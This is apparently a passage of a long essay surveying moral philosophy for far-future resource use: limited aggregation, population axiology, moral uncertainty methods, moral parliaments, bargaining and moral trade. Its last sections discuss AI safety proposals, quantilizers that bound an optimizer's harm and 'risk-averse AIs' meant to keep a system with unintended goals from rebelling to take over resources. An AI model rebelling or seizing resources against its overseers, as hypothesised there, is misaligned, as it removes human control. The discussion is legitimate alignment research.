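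Curran and Heikkinen both argue that such verdicts conflict with strong longtermism, the view that in many decisions we ought to do whatever is best for the far future. Most projects for the far future give each person only a tiny chance of a large benefit. Curran concludes that, on these views, choosing such a project over saving people now would often be wrong, not just optional.

Heikkinen adds cases where the benefits are certain but small. A donor could save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will treat a million people's minor ailments over hundreds of years. Under limited aggregation, the donor should save the one life. Preventing extinction might be a similar case if coming into existence benefits a person less than escaping extreme poverty does. Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against limited aggregation, because adapting longtermism to it would rule out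 nearly everything they recommend.

These conclusions depend on discarding tiny risks no matter how many people face them. On Curran's reasoning, Arthur should save one patient even if the research would halve a one-in-a-million risk to all eight billion people alive, which would save 4,000 lives on average. That is hard to accept. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) argues against the most popular versions of both approaches and holds that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people instead of certain harm of the same kind to a few. If that is right, limited aggregation leaves more room for protecting future generations than Curran and Heikkinen suggest, though it still doesn't let trivial benefits to future people outweigh a life.

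### Thresholds between lives

The relevance view gives little guidance on which people to create, since it isn't clear that a person who may never exist has any claim. Some philosophers therefore build a similar limit into their theory of value. On a lexical view of populations, no number of lives barely worth living is as good as one excellent life, which avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

Jacob Nebel defends such a view in *Totalism without Repugnance* (2022). He ranks populations by their total welfare, but he doesn't assume that enough of a lesser good always adds up to more than a greater one. Unlike average utilitarianism, his theory doesn't make our choices depend on how well distant aliens live. It also has versions for suffering and for the length of a single life. Under the second, a person could prefer an excellent life to any number of years barely worth living.

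The main difficulty resembles Norcross's chain. It arises from a long row of lives, from excellent to barely worth living, each only slightly worse than the one before. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* (2022), Elliott Thornley explains that a lexical view must either imply that somewhere in the row, one life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or leave a vast range of populations unranked. On Nebel's theory, some populations can't be compared.

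Thornley argues that this is little reason to prefer views without such thresholds, because they face an analogous dilemma. Total utilitarianism, for example, also has a sharp break, between barely good and barely bad lives. Enough barely good lives can make up for any amount of agony, but barely bad lives can't make up for any of it, however many there are.

A threshold between lives would stop an optimizer from filling galaxies with barely good lives if it could create excellent ones. But the optimizer would still have a reason to use every galaxy. If it added up lives above the threshold in the ordinary way, it would look for the kind of life that produced the most welfare per unit of energy, which might be one barely above the threshold.

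### How far this restrains each kind of value

Limited aggregation restrains concern for insects most clearly when their minor discomforts compete with a human life. But one star system might be enough to meet the serious needs of everyone now alive. Once an optimizer had met those needs, the insects' claims could still determine how it used the other galaxies.

Limited aggregation affects the wish for more happiness similarly. It would stop an optimizer from killing people merely to give vast numbers of minds a slightly better afternoon. The optimizer might still have to let one person die to save ten digital minds from deletion, since each of them could lose as much as a human would. A single mind capable of enormous pleasure could also have a stronger claim than any human. Limited aggregation would then prevent any number of far weaker human claims from outweighing that mind's claim.

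The restriction on adding up small claims mostly doesn't limit the love of untouched nature. Lifeless planets have no wellbeing, and therefore no claims for the relevance view to protect, but the view still allows people to value them for their own sake. Someone who thinks no number of untouched craters is worth a human life could still want to keep 20 billion galaxies empty, because people could meet their serious needs without them.

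For purity, the effect depends on whether the value is a mild preference or an absolute rule. In the example of the distant weddings, each person on Earth had a distaste for Vera's forbidden meat only a millionth as strong as a guest's pleasure in it. With a cut-off of a thousandth, that distaste doesn't count however many people share it, so the guests can eat. An absolute rule would still forbid the meal, because its force doesn't come from adding up small claims.

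## Weighing values when unsure which moral theory is right

Few people can be certain that limited aggregation is right. Someone who thinks the rescuers should free Jones at once may still think total utilitarianism could be right. She is morally uncertain, meaning that she doesn't know which moral theory to apply, even if she knows exactly how many people are watching the match and how much the shocks hurt.

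Some philosophers think that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should simply do what the true theory requires, whatever her doubts. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, find this unhelpful because she can't tell which theory is true. Most other approaches use her credence in each theory, meaning how probable she thinks it is.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

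An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that a person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is her credence in the first theory, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory.

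One of their arguments concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a question of fact, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral question. If the two kinds of doubt called for different ways of deciding, she might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat the chicken.

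It can make sense to give a moral theory a probability even though the theory is presumably either true or false whatever happens. The thousandth digit of pi is fixed too, yet a person who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

The method is attractive mainly because it accounts for how much is at stake under each theory, but this also lets an unlikely theory determine the decision. Suppose a woman is 99% confident in limited aggregation and 1% confident in total utilitarianism. A billion people are watching the match and, as before, 0.01 units of welfare are at stake for each viewer and 1,000 for Jones.

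| | Credence | Free Jones at once | Let him wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited aggregation | 99% | 0 | −1,000 |
| Total utilitarianism | 1% | −10,000,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100,000 | −1,000 |

She should therefore leave Jones where he is, although she is almost sure this is wrong. With a billion viewers, any credence in total utilitarianism above one in 10,000 is enough to lead to this conclusion, and the threshold falls as the number of viewers grows.

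Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give a more extreme example, a theory on which killing even the smallest insect is as bad as killing a human. Suppose a farmer gives this theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and ploughing her field will kill ten million insects but grow food that saves one person's life. The expected loss equals ten human deaths, so she shouldn't plough.

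Fanaticism can arise from uncertainty about moral theories as well as facts, and infinite stakes make it worse. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but has a tiny credence in a theory on which lying is never permissible. If that theory makes lying infinitely bad, maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires him not to lie. But he should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely bad. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the method cannot guide his choice.

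MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble for ordinary decisions, so whatever solves that problem will probably solve this one. They may be right, but nobody has a satisfactory solution to either. They also suggest treating absolutism as a theory that ranks options without specifying how much worse one is than another. Doug could then use a voting rule that needs only rankings, which would keep absolutism from outweighing his other beliefs. That approach wouldn't help the farmer, whose unlikely theory has large but finite stakes.

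### How large populations favour total views

Greaves and Ord show that maximizing expected choiceworthiness favours total utilitarianism whenever a choice affects enough lives. They compare the total view with average and variable value views, and with person-affecting views, on which the only people who matter are those who already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

Adding one person with a welfare of 10 to a population with an average of 20 is always a gain of 10 on the total view. On the average view it is a loss, which shrinks as the population grows, from about 0.9 for a population of ten to about a billionth for a population of ten billion. If someone gives 1% credence to the total view and 99% to the average view, and compares the two theories' numbers directly, she should add the person once the population exceeds 98. A different exchange rate between the theories would move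 this threshold, but a large enough population would always pass it.

This is the reverse of a variable value view, which moves away from the total view as the population grows.

Greaves and Ord also estimate how much credence the total view needs in two more realistic choices. In both, the rival is a person-affecting view, and improving existing people's lives has the same value on both views.

| | Reducing the risk of extinction | Settling other planets |
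|---|---|---|
| Cost to people now alive | 0.1% of lifetime welfare | 10% of welfare for 100 years |
| Possible gain | 1 in 100,000 lower risk of losing a million years of human life on Earth | 100,000 planets, each settled for 200,000 years |
| Size of each new population | 7 billion per century | A tenth of Earth's, with half the quality of life |
| Stakes on the total view, compared with the rival | 99 times as large | 100 million times as large |

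So a person should pay to reduce the risk if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the rival view, and should pay for settlement if that ratio is more than about one in 100 million. The settlement figure assumes one planet in a million in a single galaxy. The threshold would be far lower for an optimizer with 20 billion galaxies.

Strictly speaking, the dominant view is often a form of critical-level utilitarianism. A person with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 10 should act as if she had 50% credence in a critical level of 2. The difference between this and the total view matters little for excellent lives, but it could lead her to oppose creating vast numbers of mediocre ones.

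Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with people who think this counts against the method itself. On this method, even someone with very little credence in the total view must accept a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the many lives are barely above her effective critical level. Greaves and Ord compare that result with Pascal's mugging, but they think the two realistic choices are more like insuring a house, because an honest inquirer's credence in the total view or its relatives should probably be at least 1%. It's hard to see why an optimizer's choices would also be more like insurance, since its populations could be as large as those in the philosophers' examples.

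Other unbounded views can compete with the total view. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views, which give suffering extra weight, can also be unbounded. Suppose a person has 90% credence in the total view and 10% in a view that multiplies suffering by 1,000. If both views value happiness equally, she should multiply suffering by about 101, and should oppose settling a galaxy if suffering would make up more than about 1% of its combined happiness and suffering.

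### Why stakes don't carry over from one theory to another

That result depends on assuming that the views agree about happiness. They could instead agree about suffering, with the asymmetric view giving happiness only a thousandth of its usual value. With the same credences, the person should then multiply suffering by only about 1.1 and welcome the settlement unless suffering would make up more than about 47% of the total.

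Neither assumption follows from the views themselves. Each view ranks outcomes and determines how large one difference in value is relative to another. Multiplying all its numbers by a thousand leaves those comparisons unchanged, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Comparing the stakes on one theory with those on another, called an intertheoretic comparison, therefore requires something beyond the theories themselves.

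Finding a case where two theories agree may not set a consistent exchange rate between them, because different cases can give different rates. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example using utilitarianism and a form of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. Both hold that giving nine more years to each of two people the same age is twice as good as giving them to one. If the people are 16, nine more years for one of them are worth 9 to a utilitarian and 1 to a prioritarian, since √25 − √16 = 1. If they are 64, the same nine years are still worth 9 to a utilitarian but about 0.54 to a prioritarian. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units if the people are 16 and about 16.5 if they are 64.

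Some philosophers conclude that comparisons of value across moral theories are meaningless, which would leave expected choiceworthiness undefined for most real disagreements. Others look for a rule that puts every theory on a common scale, a method they call normalization.

### Three theories and two options

To show how much the rule matters, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian theories. The first sets no limits on value. The second sets both an upper and a lower limit. The third subtracts the bad things in a future from the good ones, then limits how good the result can be but not how bad.

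| Future | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Her safety-focused option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. Her upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. For simplicity, the calculations below treat a near-best future as the best possible outcome and dystopia as the worst.

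If she uses the table's values as given, she sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every theory. The safety-focused option then scores 0.05 on the theory without limits and 0.77 on each of the others, an average of 0.53. The upside-focused option scores 0.6 on the first two theories but about −999 on the third, because it has a 10% chance of a future worth −10,000. Its average is about −333.

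Range normalization gives every theory the same distance between its worst and best outcomes. A difference of 10,001 units on the third theory then counts for no more than a difference of 2 units on the others, so the possible dystopia loses most of its weight in the decision.

Variance normalization divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that every theory's scores are spread equally widely around their average. The standard deviation depends on which outcomes the decision-maker includes and how heavily she weights them.

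The pairwise method considers what the theories have in common, two at a time:

1. The theory without limits and the theory with only an upper limit both count each further unit of suffering in full. The worst future should therefore be equally bad on both, which means multiplying every score on the theory without limits by 10,000.
2. The two theories with an upper limit agree about choices among good futures, so their scores for the best future should stay equal.

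The best future is then worth 10,000 under the theory without limits and 1 under the others. The table shows the average scores under each method. The units differ from row to row, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0, best future at 1 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Equal range from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Equal variance, with the four futures weighted equally | 0.35 | 0.46 |
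| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill used other assumptions about the spread of outcomes and found the safety-focused option slightly ahead under equal variance. So even someone who has settled on equal variance may not know which option to choose.

They reject methods that fix a theory's scale by its best or worst feasible future, because these make the theory's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose someone is choosing between two plans that would each help a known number of people. If the best feasible future always counts as 1 on the theory without limits, the discovery makes that future more than a billion times better in absolute terms, so each person helped counts for less than a billionth as much as before. The theory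 would lose nearly all its influence over the choice, although neither plan had changed.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord raise another problem for equal ranges. Suppose a murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose limits are the value of saving ten billion lives and the badness of ten billion lives of agony. Her other 1% is in an absolutist theory with only two levels, permissible and forbidden. Equal ranges make one lie as bad as the whole distance between the utilitarian limits, so she must not lie. This would still be true if her credence in absolutism were only one in 100 million.

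They prefer equal variance for theories that really can't be compared. They reason that a theory on which all options are equally good never affects a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal, which is their standard deviation. Equal variance also reduces the influence of absolutism, which puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale.

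Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on both the variance and pairwise methods, the difference between extinction and the best future should be greater on the unbounded theory than on the others. A person who is unsure whether value has a ceiling should therefore often act much as if it had none, at least when every option is better than extinction. They mention one reply, which is that if an unbounded theory's influence could be divided among all the ways the universe might have been, it would do the most good where far more value is possible than here, leaving it little influence over our choices. The reply is ingenious, but it assumes that a theory can have an interest in what happens in other universes.

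### Following the most credible theory

A person can avoid all these comparisons by acting on whichever theory she finds most probable. A theory about insects that she gives a one-in-a-million chance of being right then has no influence unless the most probable theory ranks her options equally.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that includes vertebrates such as pigs, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to an absolute ban on eating pork. If she followed her favourite theory, the one she finds most likely, she would order the pork pie, since she would enjoy it most. But the other three theories, which together have 60% of her credence, forbid it. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance of being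 permissible. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, she would probably order lentil curry, because on the theories that count animals, an animal's death matters much more than a slightly better dinner.

What the rule recommends also depends on how a person counts theories. Under the rule, someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival should follow utilitarianism. If she then splits utilitarianism into two versions with 30% each, she should follow the rival, even if both versions recommend the same act. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible fixes this problem but still ignores stakes.

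Under extreme optimization, an agent that acts only on its most probable moral theory also leaves no resources for the others. If it had 51% credence in total utilitarianism and 49% in a theory that forbids replacing humanity, it would turn the whole affectable universe into hedonium.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) sketched an alternative that he described as a kind of metaphor. A person imagines that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to her credence in that theory, and she does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord favour a version that uses proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, delegates negotiate compromises and trade votes on one question for votes on another.

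In a parliament with a million seats, the theory about insects has one delegate. She has only one vote on each question, however high the stakes are on that theory. She can trade all her other votes for support on pesticides, so a theory can gain influence over the questions where its stakes are highest by giving up influence elsewhere. With this voting rule, 51% of the delegates can't ignore the other 49%, so they have a reason to look for compromises.

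The lottery is harder to accept when there is only one decision. Suppose strict negative utilitarians hold 1% of the seats and the motion is to empty the universe. If every delegate votes for her first choice, the motion has a 1% chance of passing. The other delegates would presumably offer a great deal to prevent this, perhaps a strong guarantee against suffering in every settled galaxy. But a delegate who knows this could win concessions by demanding something extreme at first.

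A parliament also needs rules about what it may vote on and how. Newberry and Ord concede that every voting method has some theoretical defect, and they describe the parliament as a family of solutions. Two people with the same credences could therefore adopt different reasonable parliaments and reach opposite decisions.

### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the delegates with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. With two theories, the agent chooses the option that maximizes

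(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ is the option's value on the first theory, and p₁ is the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is what happens if the theories reach no agreement, and d₁ is its value on the first theory.

Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million multiplies every option's result by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The formula therefore needs no intertheoretic comparisons, and a theory can't dominate just because its numbers are large. Splitting a theory into two identical versions makes no difference either, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

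The formula tends to select compromises. Suppose one theory values three options at 1, 0.7 and 0, the other values them at 0, 0.7 and 1, and each theory's disagreement value is 0. The agent should then choose the middle option whenever her credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. If there are only two options and the theories disagree about them, the usual result is a lottery in which the probability of choosing each theory's preferred option equals the agent's credence in that theory.

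Much then depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. Countries that fail to agree might go to war or walk away, but there is no fact about what happens when bargaining between a person's moral theories fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available outcome according to each theory and doing nothing.

In the three-theory example, the result depends on the disagreement point. If it is extinction, the theory with only an upper limit effectively blocks the upside-focused option, which scores −999 under that theory, because no theory has to accept an agreement worse than disagreement. This could happen even if the agent gave the theory a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. If the disagreement point is instead the worse of the two options on each theory, the agent should hold a lottery with a one-in-three chance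 of the upside-focused option. Bargaining can therefore stop a fanatical theory from winning because of its high stakes but still let it win by veto.

Results can also change if theories bargain over all future decisions together instead of one at a time, because they can then trade across decisions. An earlier abstract, *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, calls bargaining only "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better overall, though they don't find the comparison clear-cut.

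### Dividing the resources

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a form of internal bargaining in which a person divides her resources among imaginary representatives of moral theories, in proportion to her credence in each theory. A donor with 70% credence in a theory focused on people and 30% in one focused on animals would start by splitting her money 70 to 30, and the representatives could then make deals with each other.

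If an agent with 20 billion galaxies divided them among moral theories in proportion to its credence in each, satiable values would get ample resources. A theory with a credence of one in a million would get 20,000 galaxies, vastly more than are needed to preserve one wild Earth. A linear theory with the same credence would get the same number, which could produce only a tiny fraction of the value possible under that theory. But its higher stakes wouldn't reduce the other theories' shares, because shares depend only on credence.

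Some choices can't be divided in this way. The agent can't accept 30% of a gamble with humanity's survival. If a theory holds that suffering anywhere is terrible, giving it 10% of the galaxies isn't enough when the other 90% contain a great deal of suffering. A share is also not enough for someone who wants every galaxy left untouched. Division works best when a theory's goals can be met within its own share, whatever happens in the rest.

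A strict split can also be wasteful. Suppose a project is a thousand times better under one theory than anything else the agent could fund, while the money allotted to the other theories has only trivial uses by their standards. If the theories can be compared, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would move that money to the project. Under a fixed split, the money stays where it is unless the theories' representatives agree on a trade.

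### Parliaments in practice

Rethink Priorities has built an online moral parliament for charitable giving. Users give seats to different moral worldviews and compare how several decision rules would divide a budget among projects. This makes it easy to see when a recommendation depends on the rule rather than on the user's moral beliefs, but users still have to decide for themselves which rule to use.

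Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to choosing values for AI systems. They discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. In their example, a person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

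Dale and Saad point out that such arguments can matter even if they are unsound, because they may change how confident people should be in different moral theories, and a capable AI system might revise its values in response to one. In a moral parliament, an argument that halved someone's confidence in a theory would halve its seats but leave it some influence. Under a rule of following only the most credible theory, the same argument could let a rival theory determine how every galaxy is used.

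Several of the debunking arguments they cite would move seats towards impartial consequentialism. Some philosophers have used them against egoism but not against universal benevolence, others against absolute rules and in favour of judging acts by their consequences, and others against favouring our own species. If these arguments succeed, they weaken many of the beliefs that keep people from giving the galaxies to insects or hedonium. But evolution also shaped our liking for pleasure and our horror of pain, so a similar argument could reduce our confidence that either one matters as much as it seems to.

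## Sharing resources between values and optimizing less hard

People with different values could divide the universe much as a person unsure about morality might divide a budget among moral theories. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society where most people would be content with common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. It would then have nearly everything it wants, and the utilitarians would lose only one part in 20 billion of the value they could otherwise have had.

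This works because the majority's value is satiable. The table shows what happens with other pairs of values if both sides have equal bargaining power.

| One side wants | The other side wants | Likely deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flourishing galaxy | As much bliss as possible | One galaxy for the first side, the rest for the second | Both get nearly everything |
| As many reefs as possible | As many forests as possible | Ten billion galaxies each | Both get half |
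| As many untouched galaxies as possible | As much bliss as possible | Ten billion galaxies each | Both get half |
| Every galaxy untouched, with no credit for part of them | As much bliss as possible | None | One side gets nothing it wants |

Preferences about what happens everywhere don't always prevent a deal. Vera wants nobody in the universe to eat her forbidden meat, and utilitarians who planned to fill their galaxies with hedonium could promise her that without changing their plans, because hedonium doesn't eat. The wedding guests would have to give up a custom they love, so they would want something in return. The person in the last row asks the other side to give up everything and has nothing to offer that would make up for it. The difficulty comes from what each side wants the other to do, as with Prude and Lewd in Sen's example.

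### Trading for moral reasons

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives a small example of such a deal. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to his cause if he stops eating meat. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he considers giving up meat a small sacrifice to get several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Ord defines moral trade as an exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

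People with opposing values can still both gain from a trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other, each sees the two campaign donations together as worth only $500 to their own side. Both should therefore prefer the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign. Similarly, people who want every planet to have life and people who want every planet left alone could agree not to spend their galaxies' energy on fighting each other.

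A voluntary trade has to be at least as good for each side as the default, meaning what would happen without the trade. Ord describes two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, but would each rather work alone than join the other's project. If the choice comes up every week, they can take turns. If it comes up only once, they can flip a coin, or the one whose project they choose can redirect some of her donations to the other's favourite charity.

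Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Deposits that people forfeit if they cheat can help with the first problem, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI might make it possible to write contracts nobody could break. But no contract can show what Paul would have done without the trade. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Somebody who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Ord doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because people who thought their offers were making things worse would stop making them.

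### When a minority can get what it wants

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is good and act on it, even with excellent advice from AI. They put more hope in trade between everyone else and a minority who do, perhaps as few as one person in a million. They compare this minority to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because few of their owners care about them as much as he does.

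In a society spread across galaxies, some groups might care most about our solar system, while others might not care about location. Some might want resources soon, and others might be willing to wait. If most people were indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, a minority that cared could offer the majority resources in exchange for treating those minds well, provided that good treatment took few resources.

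People with two different linear values have less to offer each other. They can both gain if some mixed use of resources serves both values, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each galaxy used this way is 70% as good as possible on both views, then using all 20 billion galaxies like this gives each side 70% of the most it could get. Splitting the galaxies evenly, with each side using its half for its own value, gives each 50%. If the mixed use is only 30% as good on each view, splitting is better for both sides. If value-efficiency varies as widely as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, a compromise between two very specific ideals will probably score far below 50% on both.

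Similar values can be harder to combine than different ones. In one example, Annie and Bob both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. They might each gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than from a deal with each other.

The results also depend on when people bargain. If the agent that valued comfort and forests bargained while poor and considered only its present wants, it might settle for a comfortable life. Once rich, it would want nearly every further galaxy for forests. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about people. However, someone who expected to become that rich might hold out for galaxies from the start.

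Wealth may not make people's linear wants more altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, since billionaires are still very poor compared with the owner of a galaxy. Overall, the arguments about convergence and trade raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

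### How threats could destroy the gains

Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his galaxies. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she spends his galaxies on things he considers worthless. In both cases Bob is worse off than if he had never met Alice, whereas a trade with her would have left him better off.

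Carrying out threats could ruin a future even if it used very few resources. For someone who gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness, suffering in about 0.1% of the universe would be enough to ruin it. The table shows how likely Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is to lead to a future with most of the possible value. The first column uses their distinction between counting good and bad together and applying a ceiling to each separately.

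| If the correct view of value is | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, good and bad counted together, bad things not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, good and bad counted together, bad things weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless other views favour similar uses of resources | Unlikely, unless other views favour similar uses of resources |

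Preventing threats therefore makes the most difference to people with bounded views, who could get almost everything they want if no one made threats. One option is a law against threats, though Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last. Bob could also try to build a reputation for never giving in, so that Alice would gain nothing by threatening him. This fails if Alice already has a reputation for always carrying out her threats. Both might then keep their word, in which case Alice would carry out her threat and the animals would suffer.

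They also admit that they haven't studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because they worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Bargaining uses other agents to limit how far a value is pursued. Another approach is to build an optimizer that doesn't pursue its value as far as it could. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01).

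This puts a limit on how much harm the agent can be expected to do, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let p(a) be the probability that a person would take action a, and let c(a) be the harm it would do, which is zero or more. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction q. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, it divides each of them by q:

probability that the quantilizer takes a = p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

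No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it would be with a person in charge. Multiplying each probability by the harm and adding up the results gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × (sum of p(a) × c(a)) = (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour. If a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, and one would cause a catastrophe that isn't reflected in the score, the person has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. If that plan has the highest score, a maximizer always chooses it, while the quantilizer chooses it one time in 100.

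*When to use quantilization* explains that, if hidden effects can only be harmful, no strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilization. An agent that concentrates on one action has no protection if that action turns out to be catastrophic. Penalizing unusual behaviour doesn't solve this, because the agent would still tend to settle on a single action.

A quantilizer would stop a minor value from taking over in many cases. If one ordinary plan in 10³⁰ would lead to a universe full of hedonium, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose such a plan at most once in 10²⁸ decisions. Someone who thinks hedonium is the best possible future would consider this a serious loss.

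### What the limit on harm leaves out

The guarantee is relative to ordinary behaviour, so it offers little protection if ordinary behaviour is dangerous. If people's usual choices carry a 2% risk of disaster, a limit of 100 times that risk is 200%, which rules nothing out.

Repeated choices can also weaken a quantilizer's limit on risk. Suppose a disaster needs two separate actions, and a person has an independent one in 1,000 chance of taking each, so the chance of both is one in a million. If both actions are in the top 1%, a quantilizer that makes the two choices separately has a 10% chance of taking each and a 1% chance of taking both. The risk has grown by a factor of 10,000, instead of the limit of 100 for a single choice. If harms add up across the choices, the factor stays at 100. The quantilizer could restore the limit by treating the whole sequence as one choice, but it would then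 have to plan every step in advance.

The calculation includes hidden harms but leaves out hidden benefits. Suppose that one ordinary action in 1,000 has a hidden harm of a million units, and one in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of the same size. A person's choices then have no hidden effect on average. If all the harmful actions are in the quantilizer's top 1% and none of the beneficial ones are, it has a 10% chance of doing the harm, for an expected loss of 100,000 units. According to *When to use quantilization*, an agent with a very general task is probably in this position, because its actions could have enormous effects, good or bad. For such an agent, only exact imitation of people keeps a guarantee. Quantilizing may still suit narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough.

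Finally, a quantilizer might hand its work to a maximizer. MIRI points out that this would be rare if people rarely do it, since the action would have a low probability to begin with. But if companies routinely give difficult jobs to powerful optimizers, handing over the work is an ordinary action and may well be among the highest-scoring ones.

### AI systems that prefer small, likely rewards

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, proposes changing how much an AI system values extra resources. They worry that a system could end up with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips, and rebel to get more resources. If it valued resources linearly and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent a rebellion.

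Thornley and MacAskill would train it to value its wealth, w dollars, at roughly

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This value has a ceiling of 1, and each extra $69 halves the remaining distance to it. A 50% chance of ruling the universe is worth 0.5. Suppose that people promise the system x dollars for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

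The smallest whole-dollar offer that works is $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to payments of about 10 cents a day. With the same doubts about payment, a system that valued resources linearly would require more than 98% of the universe. The risk-averse system would also refuse Pascal's mugger, since its choices depend much more on how likely a payment is than on how large.

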